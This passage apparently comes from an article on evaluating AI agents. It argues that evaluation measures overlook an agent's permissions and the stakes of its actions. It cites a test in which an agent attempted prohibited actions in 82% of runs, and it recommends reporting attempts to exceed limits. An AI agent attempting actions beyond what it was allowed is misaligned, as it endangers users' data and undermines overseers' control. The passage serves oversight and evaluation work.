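None of these measures reflects the stakes of an agent's actions or the permissions it had. An agent that can delete customer records could score the same on every measure as one that can only read documentation, even though a single failure by the first could do more harm than many by the second.

Permissions can also hide what an agent is inclined to do. In one test that Bouke cites, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41% of runs, so a log of only successful actions would have missed half of the runs with attempts. So developers should report what the agent was allowed to do, which of its actions were irreversible, and how often it tried to exceed its limits.
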